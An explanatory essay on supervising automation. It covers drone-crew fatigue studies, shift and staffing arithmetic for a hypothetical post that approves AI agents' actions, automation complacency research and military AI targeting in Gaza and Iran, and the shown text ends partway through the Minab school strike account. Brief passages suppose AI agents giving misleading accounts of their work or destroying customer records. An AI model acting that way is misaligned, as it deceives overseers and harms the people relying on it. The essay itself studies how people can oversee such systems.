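By the spring of 2005, the squadron had been running day and night at a wartime pace for more than three years. Thompson and colleagues tested 28 of its members, mostly pilots and the sensor operators who control a drone's cameras. Each took the same tests before and after a shift of about eight and a half hours.

Average reaction time was 11% longer after the shift, and the slowest tenth of responses took 18% longer. Night crews slowed down the most. On a mental arithmetic test, people gave 5% fewer correct answers a minute. Performance declined on all three shifts, both among pilots, who changed shift every week or two, and among sensor operators, who changed every three months.

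The pilots also flew a 90-second manoeuvre in a simulator, changing altitude, heading and airspeed at steady rates. After a shift, their errors in airspeed nearly tripled, while their altitude control improved slightly. The display showed how fast altitude and heading were changing, but the pilots had to work out the change in airspeed themselves. With only 12 pilots this is weak evidence, but it suggests that tired supervisors may struggle most with information they have to calculate themselves.

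The time between the two tests had no measurable effect on the results, so the researchers thought most of the decline probably came early in the shift. If so, sending people home an hour sooner would not help much. But a study this small could easily have missed a gradual decline.

About 54% of the group potentially met the criteria for shift work sleep disorder, in which a work schedule causes insomnia or excessive sleepiness, based on a questionnaire rather than a doctor's diagnosis. Only 7% of a comparison group, who flew on AWACS radar planes and often spent long periods away from home, met the same criteria.

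Every pilot and sensor operator was within the Air Force's limits on flying hours, so a manager who checked only the flying log would have found nothing wrong. The hours they had flown in the previous one, two or three months were also a poor guide to how tired they were.

The Predator crews were also much more likely than the AWACS crews to say that they had too little time with their partners, children and friends, even though they went home after each shift. Planners had hoped that flying drones from the United States would be easier on families.

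### A new schedule and the same fatigue

The pilots had been working five shifts, taking a day off, working another five and then taking three days off. Under the new schedule, they worked six shifts, took three days off, and changed between day, evening and night shifts once a month. This gave their bodies longer to adjust to each shift, but they still worked 67% of days, down from 71%. The squadron did not adopt all the recommended changes, partly because of staff shortages and partly because of crew preferences.

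Tvaryanas and colleagues surveyed 66 pilots and sensor operators in December 2006 and found fatigue essentially unchanged. The crews reported sleeping an average of 6.4 hours a day. Almost half scored above the level of sleepiness at which job performance becomes a concern. About 40% said they had a moderate or high chance of dozing off at the controls of an armed aircraft during a boring period.

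The researchers then used the SAFTE fatigue model to look for a better schedule. They compared four versions of the six-on, three-off pattern over 180 days, and none beat the existing one. They wanted to test patterns with more days off, but the squadron could not have staffed them. It had 6.8 crews for each ground control station, and the Air Force required 12. The modelling therefore shows only that rearranging the existing shifts would not solve the squadron's problem. The researchers concluded that the root problem was a lack of people.

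The survey could have missed a small improvement because it compared group averages and relied on how people said they felt. It also didn't include a similar squadron that kept its old schedule, so fatigue might have become worse without the change. Still, a schedule that left 40% of crews at risk of dozing off was not good enough.

An earlier survey also suggests that the squadron's problems went beyond individual sleep habits. *A Survey of Fatigue in Selected United States Air Force Shift Worker Populations* (Thompson and Tvaryanas, 2006) covered 172 people who flew or maintained Predator drones or AWACS planes. People in the drone squadron were more tired than those who worked on AWACS, whichever job they did. Flight crews were as tired as maintenance workers, even though only flight crews have detailed rest rules. Average hours of sleep did not predict how tired someone was.

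The results fit the explanation that workload and staffing mattered more than the written rest rules. The rules may still have kept the crews from being even more tired. The comparison between squadrons is also imperfect, because all the drone maintenance workers were in Iraq and all the AWACS ones were in Oklahoma.

### Longer shifts for later crews

Drone crews continued to have similar problems after the Predator studies. In an Air Force survey of more than 800 drone crew members, conducted between 2009 and 2011 and described in Air & Space Forces Magazine, 46% of Predator and Reaper pilots reported high operational stress. The researchers linked stress and exhaustion more often to long, erratic schedules than to combat exposure.

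In *U.S. Air Force Special Operations Command Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operator Fatigue Levels* (2018), Scheiman, Chappelle and Sanford studied a Reaper squadron that had too few crews for its missions. The squadron had moved from 8-hour to 12-hour shifts, with five days on and two off, so people worked at least 60 hours a week. They sometimes switched quickly between days and nights. Senior officers often waived the normal rest rules to keep the missions going.

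The researchers asked 72 pilots and sensor operators to rate how well they performed at different points in a shift. Zero meant their own average, 3 their best and −3 their worst:

| Hours into the shift | Day shift | Night shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| 12 | −1.1 | −1.5 |

The squadron got four more hours of work from each person per shift, but people thought they performed worst in those hours. Almost 30% of pilots were sleepy before a mission and 48% afterwards. Crew members said they were exhausted by the fourth shift in a row, and some worried about falling asleep while driving home.

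Nobody surveyed the squadron before it lengthened its shifts, so it is hard to tell how much of the fatigue came from the longer shifts and how much from quick switches between day and night. People also rated themselves, and tired people tend to underestimate how impaired they are, so the true decline may be larger than the table shows. The researchers recommended a return to 8-hour shifts, fewer hours a week and more staff.

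It was hard to hire enough people because demand kept growing. According to GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), an audit for Congress, the Air Force had 908 pilots for its attack drones in August 2015, 22% fewer than it had funding for. By September 2019 it had 1,320, but the shortage was still 20% because the number of funded positions had also risen.

The shortage also made it harder to train replacements. At the main training unit, only 75% of the instructor jobs for pilots and 58% of those for sensor operators were filled. Even those figures understated the problem, because the Air Force had calculated how many instructors it needed based on a 49-day course, which had since grown to 83 days.

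In 2017 the Air Force approved a policy of alternating drone crews' time in combat with time for training and leave, and planned to have it fully in place by 2024. GAO found that the service had no overall measure of whether it would have enough people by then. *Flipping the Script*, an article about the policy in From Balloons to Drones, argues that short breaks from combat are not enough and that drone crews should get the same breaks as the rest of the Air Force.

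### Choosing a rotation

A post with enough people still has to decide how often they switch between day and night work. With fast rotation, people work only two or three nights in a row, so they build up less sleep debt but never get used to nights. Slow rotation keeps them on the same shift for weeks, which gives the body clock time to adjust at least partly. Some organisations have permanent night workers instead.

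The Predator studies provide weak evidence for slow rotation. In the 2005 study, people on the faster schedule tended to do worse, but nearly all of them were pilots and everyone on the slower schedule was a sensor operator, so the difference could have come from the job. In the 2006 modelling, monthly rotation did better than a fast pattern of two day shifts, two evening shifts and two night shifts.

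In the model, permanent nights did as well as monthly rotation only if people kept sleeping by day on their days off. If they went back to sleeping at night, as people with families often want to, permanent nights did no better than fast rotation. About 40% of the crews surveyed said they rarely or never kept their working sleep times on days off. The model ignores daylight, which makes it hard for night workers to adjust fully, so it probably overstates the benefit of permanent nights. This omission may also affect its results for monthly rotation.

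The modelling is therefore some evidence against limiting crews at the invented post to three nights in a row, but not enough to abandon the limit. The airport whose screeners kept catching threats at night used short blocks of shifts, and its results came from real work. Tvaryanas and colleagues also recommend as few consecutive nights as possible, ideally one, followed by 24 hours off. Permanent nights are a reasonable option for volunteers who will keep to the same sleeping hours all week.

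The worst schedules move people to new hours before they can adjust, then keep them there long enough to build up a sleep debt. Weekly rotation can do this, and so can the US Navy's old pattern of five hours on watch and ten off. That pattern repeats every 15 hours, so each watch starts nine hours earlier by the clock than the one before, and sailors have to keep changing when they sleep.

The Navy's newer schedules repeat at the same times every day. A sailor who works four hours and then has eight off might stand watch from 4 to 8, morning and evening. This takes three teams, as the old pattern did, so the ship can follow the body clock without extra people. With three hours on and nine off, sailors get a longer break to sleep, but the ship needs a fourth team. Two short watches a day would be impractical for people who commute, but a company can still keep each person's hours the same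 throughout a block of shifts.

### What a handover costs

At every rotation, the person leaving knows things that are not on the screen. At the hypothetical post, a supervisor may know that one AI agent has been behaving oddly since midnight, that a colleague muted an alarm during a repair, or that an approval from two hours ago still allows an agent to delete files. Even an alert replacement can make a bad decision without this information.

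In *Human Factors Considerations in Migration of Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Operator Control*, Tvaryanas (2006) reviewed the research on such handovers. He found no studies that specifically tested them in drone crews, so he relied mainly on evidence from air traffic control. In a 1959 experiment, controllers performed markedly worse during their first five minutes. The drop was about half as large if the incoming controller had first worked in parallel with the outgoing one, or had watched the display and listened in.

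A later study of real controllers found that errors were most common in the first 15 minutes after taking over, and that nearly half occurred within 30 minutes. The first finding is better evidence that handovers are risky. If controllers often work for only an hour at a time, about half their errors would fall in the first 30 minutes even if handovers added no risk.

Predator drone accidents involving operator error tended to happen fairly early in a duty period. In some accidents, control passed to a station that had the wrong settings. In others, the new operator did not know enough about the state of the aircraft's systems. A handover should therefore include a check of the settings as well as a conversation.

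Longer shifts mean fewer handovers, and Army drone operators preferred them because they felt they understood the situation better. But people tire on long shifts, so Tvaryanas suggests handing over after 6 to 10 hours. His review supports an overlap in which the newcomer watches before taking control, although nobody had tested how long the overlap should last for drones. The Nellis shifts overlapped by half an hour, which would be a sensible starting point for the invented post.

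During that half hour, the newcomer should watch the outgoing supervisor handle real alerts, then explain the situation back to the supervisor, who can correct any mistakes before leaving. The two should also go through muted alarms, temporary permissions and earlier approvals that are still in effect. If a difficult case is nearly finished, it is usually better for the outgoing supervisor to finish it, as long as they are still alert.

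The company should also stagger shift changes. If four of the eight people change at 7 a.m. and the other four at 8 a.m., somebody who knows what happened overnight is always present. Keeping teams together helps too. Tvaryanas describes an experiment with simulated drones in which new teams generally needed four 40-minute missions to reach their best performance.

### How often to change supervisors

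Shorter watches keep people more alert, but the person at the console has more often just taken over. The best length balances these two effects, and a simple calculation shows what it depends on.

Suppose that a newcomer is 20% less effective for the first five minutes. Each handover then costs the equivalent of one minute of good supervision. Suppose also that effectiveness falls by 0.2 percentage points for every minute on watch. These numbers are invented, but they give the following losses:

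| Watch length | Lost to handovers | Lost to time on task | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10% | 1% | 11% |
| 20 minutes | 5% | 2% | 7% |
| 30 minutes | 3.3% | 3% | 6.3% |
| 60 minutes | 1.7% | 6% | 7.7% |
| 120 minutes | 0.8% | 12% | 12.8% |

If the decline is steady, the best length is:

best watch length = √(2 × minutes lost per handover ÷ decline per minute)

The best watch length here is about 32 minutes. The total hardly changes between 20 and 60 minutes, so the company doesn't need to find the exact best length, but very short and very long watches are bad choices. If an overlap halves the loss from each handover, the best length falls to about 22 minutes. A manager who wants shorter watches should therefore improve the handovers first.

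The 20-minute limit for airport screeners makes sense partly because each bag is a separate decision, so one screener can take over from another with little explanation. A supervisor who has spent an hour following one suspicious agent is much harder to replace, and may need to stay longer or bring in a colleague well before leaving.

At the invented post, a supervisor returning from a ten-minute break has much less to catch up on than one arriving after 12 hours at home. Colleagues in the other four seats have kept working and can explain what changed, so the company can keep its 20-minute watches at first, as long as supervisors don't have to leave in the middle of a case. It should measure missed alerts in both the first and last five minutes of a watch. If most misses come at the start, the watches are too short or the handovers are poor.

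### How many people to employ

The post needs eight people present so that five can be on watch while others take breaks. To calculate how many it must employ, a manager can use this formula:

staff = people present × 168 ÷ productive hours per person per week

A week has 168 hours. If holidays, illness and training take up 45 working days a year, someone with a 40-hour contract averages about 33 productive hours a week. Keeping eight people present around the clock therefore requires 41 staff. That is about five employees for every person present and eight for every person on watch.

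With three shift changes a day, the half-hour overlap adds another 84 hours a week and raises the total to 44 people. Dropping the overlap would save three people, but the incoming crew would have to start without seeing what the outgoing crew was doing.

These figures are still low by the Air Force's standards. The company would have about eight or nine people for every seat on watch. The Predator squadron's requirement was 12 crews per station, but it had only 6.8 and was exhausted. The company may not need as many, because drone crews also have briefings, training and other military duties. But if its supervisors have other work to do, it should count those hours too, or they will get less rest.

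Since the agents will run for only a month, the company could ask everyone to postpone their holidays and training. It would then need the 34 people worked out earlier for a full 40-hour week, or 36 with the overlap. That is reasonable if the work does end after a month, but the company would have nobody to spare if several people became ill.

### What a 60-hour week saves and costs

The cheapest plan is to give each person five 12-hour shifts a week. Covering 1,344 hours at 60 hours per person takes 22.4 people, so the company needs 23 instead of 41.

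Part of that saving appears only because the 41 includes time for holidays, illness and training and the 23 does not. With the same 45 days off a year, a 60-hour week would require 28 people. The company would still need 13 fewer people, but if it hires only 23, it has to refuse almost all leave. If two people resign or fall ill, the remaining 21 have to work 64 hours a week each.

After four weeks, each supervisor has worked 240 hours, as many as someone on a 40-hour week works in six weeks. A 12-hour shift with a half-hour overlap leaves 11.5 hours before the next one. If commuting takes an hour and a half, ten hours remain for sleep, meals and everything else. Many people will sleep for six hours or less. The sleep experiments suggest that two days off may not be enough to recover, so the supervisors may start each week more tired than the last.

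No study in this section followed a crew through a month of 60-hour weeks, so nobody can say exactly how many more alerts the supervisors would miss. But even if a careful check slowed only from three minutes to four, the five people on watch would be busy 80% of the time instead of 60%, and the average alert would wait more than two minutes before anyone opened it, up from 21 seconds. Restoring the spare capacity would take a sixth person on watch. With breaks, that means nine people present and 26 staff, so the company would lose some of its saving.

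The supervisors could instead keep checking each alert in three minutes by skipping part of the check. The log would show no delay, but more dangerous alerts might get through. The company would probably notice that it was spending less on wages long before it noticed the missed alerts.

If the month turns into a year, people start to leave. Air Force officials assumed that about 30% of drone pilots would need replacing each year. At that rate, a crew of 23 would lose about seven people a year, and the ones who stayed would have to train the replacements while working even longer hours.

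A 60-hour week may be acceptable for a few days during an emergency, with time off afterwards, but it is a poor way to run the post for a month. The company should set an end date before the longer hours begin. The Predator squadron had kept up its wartime pace for more than three years when researchers tested its crews.

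## Keeping supervisors from approving without checking

Supervisors may approve without checking even when their company gives them enough sleep, short watches and three minutes for every alert. The machine is usually right, so most of these approvals would turn out fine, and the company might not notice for months.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) uses examples from process plants and flight decks to explain why supervising automation is difficult. A company automates a job because the machine does it better than a person, then asks a person to make sure the machine is doing it properly. If the computer considers more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the supervisor can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge argues that if the company bought the computer because human judgement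 wasn't good enough, it has given the supervisor an impossible task.

Even supervisors who could check have little reason to when a machine has worked well for a long time. Managers sometimes make people keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Supervisors can likewise tick a box beside each approval without checking anything.

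Supervisors also lose the knowledge that checking requires. People learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing what happens. The first supervisors of an automated plant are often its former manual operators and still have this knowledge, but their successors never acquire it. A programmer who now approves an AI agent's code instead of writing it may likewise be relying on skills learned from writing code.

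The work is also dull. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

### What a steady machine does to attention

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that people stop checking. Forty people worked in a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which the participants were supposed to catch.

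For some people, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions it had missed. Some of them had a routine that was consistently poor, so complacency may depend on how predictable a machine seems as well as on how good it is.

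People became complacent when other work competed for their attention. When they only had to watch for malfunctions, they caught the ones the automation missed very efficiently, whichever routine they had. Complacency therefore differs from the vigilance decrement, which can affect someone with only one thing to watch.

Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey developed this idea in a 2010 review of automation complacency and automation bias. Complacency means checking a system less than its known error rate warrants. Automation bias means following a recommendation despite contrary evidence, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. They explained both in terms of attention, since a busy supervisor gives less of it to whatever the machine seems to be handling and more to everything else. This is a reasonable way to handle a heavy workload, and supervisors can do it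 without being lazy or trusting computers blindly.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not cure complacency, and training and instructions did not prevent bias. Teams were also prone to bias, so a second approver may add less safety than a manager expects, particularly if each approver assumes the other has read the file.

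### Why skipping a check can seem sensible

Checking takes time, and it can also save time by preventing damage that somebody would have to repair:

time saved per check = chance of an error × share of errors the check catches × time to repair the damage

Suppose that one in every 1,000 alerts at the invented post involves an ordinary mistake that takes an hour to fix, and that a careful check always catches it. At three minutes per check, checking 1,000 alerts would take 50 hours and save one hour. If these were the only mistakes, a supervisor who skipped the checks would be making good use of the company's time.

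Now suppose one alert in 100,000 comes from an agent that is about to destroy the customer records, and that rebuilding them would take 10,000 hours of work. This adds six minutes to the average time saved per check, so checking every alert saves twice as much time as it takes.

Supervisors will almost never see this happen. The post handles 43,200 alerts in a 30-day month, so the company has about a 35% chance of facing at least one such disaster. With 34 supervisors, each handles about 1,270 alerts and has a 1.3% chance of facing one. A supervisor who approves everything unread will almost certainly finish the month without a disaster and will have cleared more alerts than their careful colleagues.

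Careful supervisors don't learn much about the danger from experience either. Someone who checks all 1,270 alerts and finds nothing wrong can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in 420 is dangerous. The true rate could still be one in 1,000 or one in a million. A supervisor who doesn't check knows even less, since the mistakes they approved may not have been discovered yet.

Supervisors can't tell from their own experience how much checking is worthwhile. The company has to decide which actions always get a full check, based on how much harm they could do, and tell supervisors why. It also needs someone to review the supervisory post's whole record. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) recommend a separate layer of oversight for this, in which some people study an AI system's behaviour over many tasks while others check its outputs in real time.

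### Whether tired people check less

It seems obvious that tired supervisors would lean more heavily on the machine. In the few experiments that have tested this, they mostly didn't.

Psychologists in Berlin had 32 engineering students look after a simulated life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid named the fault, and the students could check the relevant readings before ordering a repair. Each student worked one session during the day and another from 4 to 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. The aid was right every time until late in the second session, when it gave a wrong diagnosis. Seven of the 16 students whose second session was during the day followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with one of the 16 whose second session was at night.

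The tired students had been more careful all along. They opened 97% of the readings needed to confirm a diagnosis, compared with 92% during the day, and spent about three seconds longer checking. Perhaps they knew they were impaired and tried to make up for it, or checking helped them stay awake. Among the students who encountered the mistake during the day, those who caught it had opened every reading they needed, while the seven who followed it had opened about 62%.

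This extra care had a downside, as the students reported more effort at night and responded more slowly to a secondary task. Half of them used a more automated version of the aid, which could also carry out the repair. They had more trouble at night when they had to go back to working without it.

This result is surprising and deserves some caution. Only eight students followed the wrong diagnosis, and all the students had been explicitly warned to check the aid. They also had plenty of time to check, because faults came about every seven minutes. And they had lost only one night's sleep, so they probably felt very tired. In the two-week sleep experiment, people on short nights stopped feeling much sleepier even as their performance kept getting worse. If people take extra care because they feel tired, a crew in its third week of bad sleep may no longer do so.

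In *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, Clegg, Wickens and colleagues used the same life-support simulation to study the effect of time of day without keeping people up all night. They tested people at either 5 a.m. or 5 p.m. The early group checked the oxygen and nitrogen levels more often. When the aid first gave wrong advice, the early group also took more steps to verify it than it had for correct advice, while the afternoon group did no more verification than before.

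The extra checking did not help them much. When the aid was right, 89% of the repairs people ordered were correct. When it was wrong, only 17% were, with no reliable difference between the groups. An inspector who counts the files a supervisor opens could therefore overestimate how many errors the supervisor catches.

Early-morning tiredness impaired performance more in another test. People handling four tasks at once noticed 85% of the red warning lights at 5 p.m. but 64% at 5 a.m. This drop occurred only when one of the other tasks, tracking, was difficult. Tired people may protect the work they consider most important and neglect the rest, which is dangerous if the warning light mattered most.

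Time on task had another effect in a study at the University of Central Florida, where 131 students supervised four simulated drones for two hours. In one task, software marked the tanks it classified as enemies in a photograph and recommended whether to authorise a strike. The students had 20 seconds to confirm or change the recommendation. The software was right 60% of the time for about half the students and 87% for the others.

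The students' accuracy with the less reliable software stayed steady for about 45 minutes, then fell over the next hour. It recovered in the last 15 minutes, perhaps because they could see that the session was nearly over. The decline was smaller with the more reliable software.

On the tank task, the students accepted fewer of the software's recommendations as time went on, although the researchers had expected tired students to accept more. They went from relying on the software too much, given its accuracy, to relying on it too little. The researchers suggest that judging the software's advice is itself work, which people drop when they want to do less. The students also left more images unopened in the second half of the session. A supervisor who starts disagreeing with the machine late in a watch may therefore be losing concentration rather than becoming more careful.

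This suggests that a good roster won't cure complacency, though fatigue is still dangerous because tired people react slowly and miss things. Supervisors may be most likely to approve without reading on an ordinary afternoon, when they are rested and nothing has gone wrong for weeks.

### Doubts from more realistic settings

Most of this evidence comes from students in simulators, and some researchers doubt that it applies to professionals. Their argument centres on the "lumberjack effect" (taller trees fall harder), the idea that more automation makes routine work easier and more accurate but leaves people worse off when the automation fails. A meta-analysis of 18 studies supported this idea, according to *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the meta-analysis.

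In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning tested the idea on expert operators in a full nuclear power plant simulator. Software guided the operators through test procedures with different amounts of automation. When a valve failed to close, operators with more automation coped no worse than the others, and they scored higher on a measure of how well they understood the situation. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model had little to offer designers of complex systems. They were already sceptical of such models, and in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* they ask why design guidance still relies on a model whose predictions are so doubtful.

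Wickens and colleagues reply that the software kept working when the valve failed, and that nobody should expect a working aid to make operators worse at dealing with a broken valve. The study also had no measure of routine performance and may have had too few crews to detect a difference. Operators' own ratings of how far the automation had left them out of the loop did fit the lumberjack effect.

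The first of these objections is convincing. An experiment on complacency needs an aid that gives wrong advice or misses something, as the aid in the Berlin experiment did. But the reply doesn't provide the missing evidence from real control rooms, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is still open. Until it is answered, the Berlin figure of seven in 16 is a poor predictor of how a professional crew will perform, though it is a reason to test one.

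Experience with AI also affects how much people trust its advice. In a survey experiment published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew the most.

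Horowitz and Kahn's results are compatible with the finding that experts are prone to bias, because an expert pilot or radiologist may know very little about AI. The results suggest that a half-day introduction to AI could leave supervisors more trusting than before, but this is a guess, because the study compared people who already differed in experience and did not train anyone. The participants were also members of the public, and no real aircraft were at stake.

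### Approving what AI agents do

People who use AI agents to write software may face this problem dozens of times a day. The agent stops to ask permission before it runs a command or changes a file, and the user clicks to approve. In 2026 Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests.

An approval rate is hard to interpret by itself. If only one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect supervisor would approve 99.9% of all requests. A high rate is therefore at most a warning sign, and finding out whether supervisors read the requests requires a proper test.

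In Anthropic's data, new users let the agent work without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving actions in advance (in the loop) to watching and stepping in when needed (on the loop). The interruptions suggest that many were still paying attention, but the data can't show what they failed to stop.

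Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, blame the design of the tools for much of the "approval fatigue" that users describe. Users have to judge whether each step is accurate and safe while trying to get their own work done. The agent produces its reasoning, plans and commands faster than anyone can read them. It can also give a misleading account of what it did, so reading its explanation can't replace checking the action itself.

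According to research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers cope by treating the agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do and by assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. Both shortcuts save a lot of time and usually work, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or when no test covers the fault.

Careless approvals may also make later agents worse. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which developers train models on the responses of users who were no longer checking properly. A bad action that a bored user approved could then count as an example of good work. Their position paper does not measure how often this happens, but the risk is a good reason not to treat every approval as a considered judgement.

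Studies that follow supervisors of AI over months are rare. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students. Each tutor had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week. Even at that slow pace, the tutors disliked how repetitive the work was. They also couldn't tell whether their feedback made any difference.

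The researchers then changed the tutors' screens. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to review made the job more stimulating, and they valued being able to share examples with one another, but they still doubted that their feedback mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better screen cannot fix this if supervisors never see the results of their interventions. A company could start by telling supervisors what happened after each refusal and what the agent would otherwise have damaged.

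The tutors reviewed conversations after the fact, and the study examined how they experienced the work, not how many errors they caught. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about approving an agent's next action.

### Which remedies are worth using

A manager who deliberately made an agent less reliable at times would create real errors for supervisors to miss, even though people in the flight simulator experiment noticed more of the machine's failures when its performance kept changing. Bainbridge also warned that operators would stop trusting a computer if somebody raised its failure rate artificially. In one study Bainbridge describes, a computer aid made overall performance worse because people still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer too.

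Varying the supervisor's work is better than varying the machine's reliability. Bainbridge suggests giving operators a short period of manual control in each shift. In the invented example, supervisors could fix a few server problems themselves each day, which would also maintain the skills they need to judge an agent's fixes. The company can also mix probes, which are test cases with known answers, into the real alerts to give supervisors something to find without any risk to the servers.

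Companies can also ask supervisors to form their own view before they see the machine's output, because people tend to agree with an output they see first. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several designs that made people think before accepting AI advice, including one that asked for their own answer first. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance more than explaining the advice did. People liked them less, though, so companies that use them can expect complaints.

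The supervisor of an AI agent can't avoid seeing a recommendation before judging, because the agent's proposed action is itself a recommendation. But the screen can show the command and the files it affects before it shows the agent's reasons. The supervisor then writes a line about what the command will do and compares it with the agent's explanation. Adding a minute to every check would again make the five people on watch 80% busy, which is too much. Adding it only for the riskiest tenth of alerts would raise the figure from 60% to just 62%. This doesn't help when the software weighs so much data that a person cannot form a view at all.

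Training that includes failures has the most direct evidence. Warnings are not enough, since the students in Berlin had been warned and seven of the 16 who met the mistake by day still followed it. In a 2008 experiment with 24 people, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey exposed some of them to the aid's failures during training, and this group later checked its advice more thoroughly than people who had only seen it work. Parasuraman and Manzey's discouraging conclusion about training may therefore be too broad. However, one small experiment is not enough to show that the effect lasts, so the company should repeat the exercise every few months.

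The drills should include advice that is wrong but plausible, because a crew that does well in outage drills may still follow bad advice. Many organisations practise for an outage, when everyone can see that the machine has stopped helping. In the experiment by Clegg and colleagues, 66% of repairs were correct when the aid was missing, compared with 17% when it was wrong. The outage always came after the wrong advice, so people may have been more alert by then, but the gap is large.

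Asking for fewer approvals would probably help more than any of this. Anthropic reported in 2025 that limiting which files and websites Claude Code could reach had cut permission requests by 84% in internal use, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions within those limits. The same cut at the invented post would leave about ten alerts an hour. Five people splitting them could spend ten minutes on each alert and be busy only a third of the time. A larger share of the remaining alerts would involve danger, so supervisors would have a better reason to read them.

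## What happened to target review in Gaza and Iran

Companies can give supervisors more time by asking them for fewer approvals. In recent wars in Gaza and Iran, armed forces asked for more. Officially, a person still approved the targets, but software helped produce targets much faster. Most of what is publicly known about those approvals comes from anonymous officers and officials.

### Twenty seconds in Gaza

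In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call on Lavender, software that the Israeli military used to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Six intelligence officers who had served in the war said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike.

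These officers said they mainly checked whether the person was a man, because the groups' armed wings did not include women. They did not have to look at the raw intelligence or find out why Lavender had picked someone. Early in the war, the military checked a few hundred targets by hand, found that about 90% belonged to the groups, and then allowed officers to use the whole list.

If one in ten of the 37,000 people on the list was marked by mistake, 3,700 should not have been there. The officer's check was too short, but a longer one would still have missed a wrongly marked man, because the officer checked only that the target was male.

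One officer told Abraham about approving dozens of targets a day at 20 seconds each. At that speed, 60 targets take 20 minutes, while an eight-hour shift with no other work would allow eight minutes for each. The officer may have had a lot of other work, but the 20 seconds may reflect how little the military asked officers to check rather than the most time they could spare. The officers also described constant pressure from their superiors to produce more targets.

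More thorough checks would have been feasible. Spending ten minutes on each of the 37,000 people would have taken about 6,200 hours, which 50 reviewers could have done in about three weeks if they spent 70% of their working time on reviews. Ten minutes is 30 times as long as 20 seconds, though it may still be too little time to decide whether to kill someone.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and that its rules required analysts to verify each target independently. Both accounts of the checks could be true, because the officers described what people did and the military described what its rules required, but they still disagree about what Lavender was for. Records of which files each officer opened, and for how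 long, could settle much of the argument, but the military has not published them.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* cites reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is about 42 an hour, three times the average over the 38-day campaign, in which 13,000 targets were struck. That rate was still far below the 1,000 decisions an hour that Army leaders had hoped Maven would make possible.

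Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US operations in the Middle East as head of Central Command, said that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the Maven Smart System cuts strike planning from hours or days to minutes. Both claims are about the work in general, not about checking a particular target.

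Faster software can leave more time for checking targets. If it saves an analyst three hours of copying data between programs, the analyst could spend those hours looking at recent satellite images. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with getting intelligence to cockpits in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes, which made crews safer. The danger is that commanders will instead use all the time saved to strike more targets.

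The totals are also a poor guide to the reviewers' workload. Cooper put the number of munitions used at 13,629, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). That is barely more than one per target, yet several munitions hit a single compound on the first day. Some "targets" may therefore be individual buildings or aim points, and one review may have covered several of them.

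The time a proper review takes matters even more. Albergotti's sources say people normally review planned targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Reviewing 1,000 targets in 48 hours at ten minutes each would require five people on duty at any time, each spending 70% of their shift on reviews. If each review took four hours, because someone had to compare years of satellite images and search for other evidence, it would require about 120. Central Command has not said how many reviewers it had.

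### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counted at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed.

The building had once belonged to the Revolutionary Guard base next door. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, but that by 2016 a fence separated the school from the base and the school had its own entrance. The school was also easy to find. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes dozens of published photos of the children and their activities.

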